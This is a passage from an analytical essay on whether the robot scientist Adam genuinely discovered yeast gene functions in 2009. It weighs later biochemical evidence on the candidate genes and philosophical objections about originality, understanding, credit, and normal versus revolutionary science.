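King's team did not publish enzyme tests for the other ten new findings. The evidence for those ten is a similarity between proteins and a difference in growth.

### King's reply and the later evidence

In Scientific American, King responded to doubts about novelty by saying that some of the links between genes and enzymes were "certainly novel", and that the knowledge was modest but not trivial. He accepted that some conclusions could be wrong but thought it unlikely that all of them were. This is a fair defence of the claim that Adam found something new, but it does not establish that all 12 findings are correct.

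King added that nobody had noted any mistakes in the two years since publication, but he knew of no scientists outside the group who had tried to reproduce the results. The lack of reported mistakes is weak evidence that the results are correct if nobody was looking for them. Outsiders could recheck the analysis, because *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* links to a separate record for each of the 20 genes.

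Databases have since adopted the team's view of YER152C. The team's notes in *YER152C* (2008) record that in February 2008 three databases described the gene's product as a "putative protein of unknown function". The Saccharomyces Genome Database, the main reference on yeast genes, now describes it as a "protein with 2-aminoadipate transaminase activity", as quoted by Ensembl. NCBI's *2-aminoadipate transaminase*, updated in September 2024, names the gene after the enzyme but lists its role in the cell only as a prediction. The new descriptions may well be based on the team's enzyme tests, so they are not clearly independent confirmation.

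The later evidence on BNA3 is less favourable. The team had argued that BNA3's protein can act on kynurenine, another small molecule, and that enzymes with this ability often act on aminoadipate too. Ohashi, Chaleckis and colleagues deleted candidate genes and measured the product of the kynurenine reaction inside the cells (*Kynurenine aminotransferase activity of Aro8/Aro9 engage tryptophan degradation by producing kynurenic acid*, 2017). ARO8 and its relative ARO9 accounted for most of the product, and deleting BNA3 alone did not reduce it. They did not test the lysine reaction, so Adam's hypothesis could still be right. But their result shows that a protein can catalyse a reaction in a test tube while contributing little to it in the cell.

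Ohashi and colleagues also grew a strain without ARO8, ARO9, BNA3 and YER152C, although King's team had reported that losing just ARO8 and BNA3 was lethal. The two results may be compatible, since Ohashi's group supplied lysine and other amino acids in the growth medium. If losing ARO8 and BNA3 is lethal only without added lysine, that would support Adam's hypothesis, but King's team did not specify such a condition in its report.

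Adam may also have missed a gene. When Ohashi's group searched the yeast genome using human enzymes, including the human version of 2-aminoadipate transaminase, they found Adam's three candidates and three others, including ARO9. *Evolutionary origin and functional diversification of aminotransferases*, a 2022 review, reports that both ARO8 and ARO9 can act on aminoadipate, but links only ARO8 to making lysine.

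ARO8 has the best support of the three, although it was the one already known. Bulfer, Brunzelle and Trievel (2013), in *Crystal structure of Saccharomyces cerevisiae Aro8, a putative [alpha]-aminoadipate aminotransferase* wrote that it had recently been identified as the lysine enzyme, but still called it "putative" in their title. A 2023 review, *Interconnected Set of Enzymes Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates and Ornithine Derivatives*, calls the fungal enzyme "poorly known" and counts two such enzymes in yeast, not three. Adam's work added plausible candidates, but biologists do not seem to regard the puzzle as solved.

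## What a discovery requires: originality, understanding and importance

Even if all 12 of Adam's new findings are correct, Adam may not have discovered them. That depends on what counts as a discovery, and there is no agreed definition. The computer scientist Raúl Valdés-Pérez defined it as "the generation of novel, interesting, plausible, and intelligible knowledge". Coley and colleagues, who quote this definition, point out that each of its criteria is subjective.

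Adam's findings do fairly well if a discovery must be plausible, intelligible, novel and interesting. They are plausible, and intelligible because each is a short statement that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme. Their novelty is less clear. Coley and colleagues note that "novel" usually means more than new, and implies that the result was not obvious or that nobody could have predicted it. Biologists had not published Adam's 12 pairings of gene and enzyme, but a standard comparison of protein sequences would have suggested them. How interesting the findings are depends on whether the reader studies yeast.

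The definition also sets no requirements for the discoverer. People must be able to understand the result, but whoever or whatever produced it need not. Most objections to King's use of "discovered" add such a requirement. Critics have held that a discoverer must originate the idea, understand it, or find something important.

### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer designed by her collaborator Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to do. King's team acknowledged in the Science paper that someone could similarly argue that Adam's discoveries were implicit in the way people had set up the problem. When the paper came out, Yong also wrote that the answers were "effectively hidden in the information it was programmed with".

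Applied to Adam, the argument runs as follows:

1. Adam's hypotheses followed from its model of yeast, its databases and its rules.
2. People supplied the model, the databases and the rules.
3. Whatever follows from material that people supplied is not original to the machine.
4. Therefore Adam's hypotheses were not original to Adam.

The argument is right about how Adam worked, since anyone who ran the same programs on the same data would have got the same list of genes. But its general principle, that nothing original can follow from supplied material, is doubtful. Every theorem in mathematics follows from axioms, yet a mathematician who proves one has still discovered something. Don Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil likewise followed from other people's papers. In the August 2026 survey, King argues that joining known facts in a way no one had recognised can be creative, and suggests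 asking whether the system changed what people could predict, explain or do. Adam did this in a small way by giving biologists particular genes to test.

A defender of Lovelace could answer that Swanson worked out for himself how to connect the papers, while Adam connected genes using a method its programmers had worked out. King addresses this objection in Scientific American with a comparison borrowed from Alan Turing. He argues that teachers do not get all the credit for their pupils' discoveries, so it would be unfair for people to claim all the credit for their machines' ideas.

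That argument is a good answer to anyone who would give Adam no credit, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much credit Adam deserves. A pupil who becomes a scientist applies the teacher's methods to problems the teacher never considered, and may eventually replace those methods. Adam's software learned to tell growth curves apart, but it formed hypotheses by a fixed procedure. It was more like a student who carries out a given list of steps for 13 enzymes, and who deserves some credit for the results but not for the method.

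King and colleagues gave a different reply in 2018. They argued that robot scientists learn from observing the physical world, so their conclusions are "not purely deductive". This is right about confirming hypotheses, since nobody could have worked out from Adam's program how yeast without YER152C would grow. Nor did the program guarantee success, as two of the 20 hypotheses missed the significance threshold. Yong's phrase therefore goes too far, because Adam's databases contained the candidates but not the evidence for them.

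The reply is weaker for forming hypotheses, which Adam's software could do before the robot grew any yeast. The program and its data determined which hypotheses the software formed, even though it used abduction, which, unlike deduction, can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

Adam's experiments produced new information, but that alone does not make Adam a discoverer. A thermometer also gives readings that its maker could not have predicted, and nobody calls it a discoverer. Adam differs from a thermometer because its software had worked out which measurements to make and what they would mean for a particular gene. King's case therefore depends on two steps together. The software proposed a specific claim by routine inference, and the experiment then provided new evidence about it.

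Some researchers avoid the question of originality by treating discovery as a kind of search. Patrick Langley, who helped develop the early discovery program BACON, told Communications of the ACM that people used to search the space of possible laws and models themselves and can now hand some of the searching to machines. On this view Adam made discoveries, because it searched for genes and found some. But someone has to decide what the space contains, and people made that decision for Adam.

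King and colleagues conceded in 2018 that Lovelace's objection has "real teeth", because Adam did not seek out its own problems. They may have conceded more than they needed to, because doctoral students often work on problems their supervisors chose and can still discover the answers.

A more serious limit on Adam's originality was the language in which it expressed its hypotheses. King writes in the 2026 survey that a scientist can discover only what its language can represent, and that many major discoveries involved introducing new concepts. Adam's model described genes, enzymes, metabolites and reactions. Adam could not add a new kind of thing to that list, so it could not consider the rival explanation for its result on BCY1. It could find new combinations of the concepts it had, which is a real but limited kind of originality.

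### Whether a discoverer has to understand

Stevan Harnad, a professor of cognitive science at the University of Southampton, denied that machines can make discoveries. "Machines don't discover," he told Whittock in May 2009. "People discover, and people design machines to help them discover." His reasons are clearest in a comment on whether computers can lie, where he said that a computer processes data and can no more lie or tell the truth than a letter can. In his view, whether the data are correct depends on how a user interprets them and how that interpretation relates to reality. If Harnad is right, Adam produced data and people made the discoveries by interpreting them.

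Adam is a harder case for this view than a program that only prints text. It used its record of a gene to direct a robot arm to a particular strain, then used that strain's growth as evidence for or against a hypothesis, without needing a person to interpret the data in between. King argues in Scientific American that Adam had "knowledge" and not merely information, because it used that information to reason and to guide its interactions with the physical world, though he accepts that this is open to philosophical debate. Harnad could still answer that people set up the connection between the record and the strain, so any meaning in it came from them.

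Another objection is that a robot scientist is not really doing science because it is not aware of doing it. King and colleagues replied that the same argument would apply to chess computers, but that they knew of no philosopher who had argued that chess computers do not really play chess.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Playing chess means making legal moves in a game, which a machine can do without being aware of anything. Discovering something normally means coming to know it, so awareness may matter more. But scientists can judge whether a result is new and well supported without knowing whether the discoverer was aware of anything. In a 2026 survey, King accepts the factual part of the objection and says that even current AI systems do not reliably know that they are doing science. The remaining dispute is about whether discovery requires awareness, which Adam's data cannot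 settle.

Understanding can also mean the practical ability to use ideas well. King told Communications of the ACM that Adam "knows far more facts than any human" but has no deep understanding of biology, which he thought necessary for manipulating concepts in novel ways. For example, Yong said Adam lacked the intuition that something unexpected could be the start of a big discovery. This limits what Adam could discover, but it could still have made discoveries, because matching genes to enzymes did not require that kind of insight.

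### Who gets the credit

Other scientists accepted Adam's findings partly because they trusted the humans on its team. King and colleagues write that the team could publish Adam's data mainly because its human members already had credibility in their field. Adam could not answer a reviewer's questions or take responsibility for a mistake. But a new researcher who publishes with a well-known supervisor also benefits from the supervisor's reputation, and may still have done the work.

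In the 2026 survey, King proposes that scientific credit should depend on intellectual contribution. He would give an AI system substantive credit if it generated the essential hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment and produced the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Adam's software generated the hypotheses, but for the lysine enzyme, the decisive experiment was arguably the test on purified proteins, which people carried out.

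It is also unclear whether the discovery depended on Adam. Ohashi's group later found the same three candidate genes without a robot. Still, King's team found no earlier evidence linking BNA3 or YER152C to the enzyme. By King's own standard, Adam has a good claim to credit for proposing these two genes, but a weaker one for the finding as a whole.

Patent law is less flexible. King pointed out in Scientific American that under US law only a "person" can invent something. This is still the rule, according to the 2026 survey, and Britain's highest court ruled the same way in 2023. These rules determine who can legally be an inventor, not who or what had the idea. King warns that organisations could exaggerate their employees' contributions in order to patent what a machine had largely invented.

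### Normal science and revolutions

People who accept that Adam discovered something can still doubt that it was important. Will Bridewell, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, told New Scientist that Adam was operating only at the level of a graduate student, according to a press digest reproduced in *Robot Independently Discovers Scientific Knowledge* (2009) on Dan Kohn's blog. But graduate students make and publish real discoveries, so Bridewell was conceding a good deal. *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* (Strickland, 2009) reported that King also considered the results modest, but "certainly a contribution to knowledge" and publishable.

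The best-known criticism came from the physicists Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, and Elihu Abrahams of Rutgers. They relied on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary science. In normal science, researchers solve problems within an accepted framework, such as Newton's physics, while in revolutionary science they replace the framework, as Einstein did with relativity.

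Anderson and Abrahams wrote to Science in June 2009, after it had published the Adam paper and a paper on the Cornell program that found laws of motion. They called King's team "seriously mistaken about the nature of the scientific enterprise". They thought normal science does not add very much to knowledge. Even if machines could contribute to normal science, they wrote, "we see no mechanism" by which machines could create a revolution and so establish a new physical law.

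The criticism that Adam did only normal science does not contradict King's claim. Finding the functions of yeast genes is normal science, and King's team had already called the results modest. The criticism counts against Adam only if normal science cannot produce discoveries, which would mean that hardly any human scientist has made one either.

The team replied that August in *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009), a letter that King also signed. They objected that Anderson and Abrahams were dismissing the vast bulk of science as unimportant. This is a strong point, and Kuhn's own account supports it. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view that a revolution follows a crisis in which discrepancies between theory and data have built up. Researchers find many of those discrepancies while doing normal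 science.

King and colleagues note that philosophers of science have often concentrated on physics, whereas most hypotheses in modern biology concern particular facts, such as which gene encodes which enzyme. Requiring a discovery to be a new physical law would therefore exclude most discoveries in biology, whether made by humans or machines.

King's team agreed that machines could not yet do revolutionary science, but wrote that some critics' inability to imagine a mechanism did not mean that none existed. That is correct, but it is not evidence that one exists. The team suggested gradual improvement as a mechanism, as in chess, where computers slowly got better until they played at world championship level. They argued that ability in science also forms a continuum, from robot scientists through most human scientists to Darwin or Newton. They cited the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek,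 who thought that the best physicist in 100 years' time might not be human.

### Testing the chess analogy

The gap between human and machine ability can close quickly, as it did in chess. In February 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in a six-game match. Fifteen months later, an improved Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

But chess is an unusually convenient problem for a machine. The board and pieces are fixed, and every game has a clear result, so programmers can tell whether a change has helped. King acknowledges part of this in Scientific American, where he calls chess a "bounded, abstract world" and expects science to be harder because its experiments take place in the physical world. A bigger difference is that a chess program never has to invent a piece or change the rules, which is roughly what scientists do in a revolution. No rating system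 puts a yeast geneticist and Newton on the same scale, either. The analogy assumes a continuum between them, which Anderson and Abrahams disputed.

King stated the argument more carefully in the Robohub interview of April 2026, saying that if there is no sharp cutoff between current machines and the greatest scientists, nothing will stop machines from improving until they overtake people. King was unsure whether a machine could be a genius at physics while knowing nothing else, as chess computers know only chess. But people once wrongly thought that chess required broad understanding too, so intuitions about what machines need are not very reliable.

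Kaiser and colleagues answer the demand for a mechanism more specifically. They propose conditions that a machine would have to meet to produce revolutionary mathematical theories, and argue that new concepts come from combining or modifying old ones. For example, Newton's second law, F = ma, changed the meanings of force, mass and acceleration by stating a new relationship between them. Einstein developed the concept of space-time from existing ideas of space and time together with a different geometry. If this is right, inventing a new concept is less mysterious than it seems, and a machine that could relate concepts mathematically might do it. However, these are only necessary conditions, so a machine could meet all of them and still not produce a revolutionary theory.

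The letter from King's team ended by suggesting that people and machines together might do revolutionary science that neither could do alone. King's 2026 survey is more cautious about such teams. It cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although gains were more likely in open-ended creative tasks.

Neither side has changed its position much. Abrahams told Communications of the ACM a few years later that nothing since the letter had changed his mind. King agreed in the same article that "the things which the great scientists do are still a long way off". In April 2026 King still thought that AI systems were nowhere near matching Einstein's 1905 work on relativity. One reason, according to the August survey, may be that training a model to predict existing scientific text rewards it for conforming to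 what scientists have already written, so even a model that reproduced the literature perfectly might never produce a revolution. King nevertheless expects machines to overtake human scientists eventually.

More recent AI systems have shown more originality than Adam did. The agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran in 2026 produced formal proofs without being given any scientific ideas, which counts against the view that computers cannot originate anything. But these proofs do not provide what Anderson and Abrahams said machines could not, because a physical law has to survive experiments, whereas mathematicians establish a theorem by proof.
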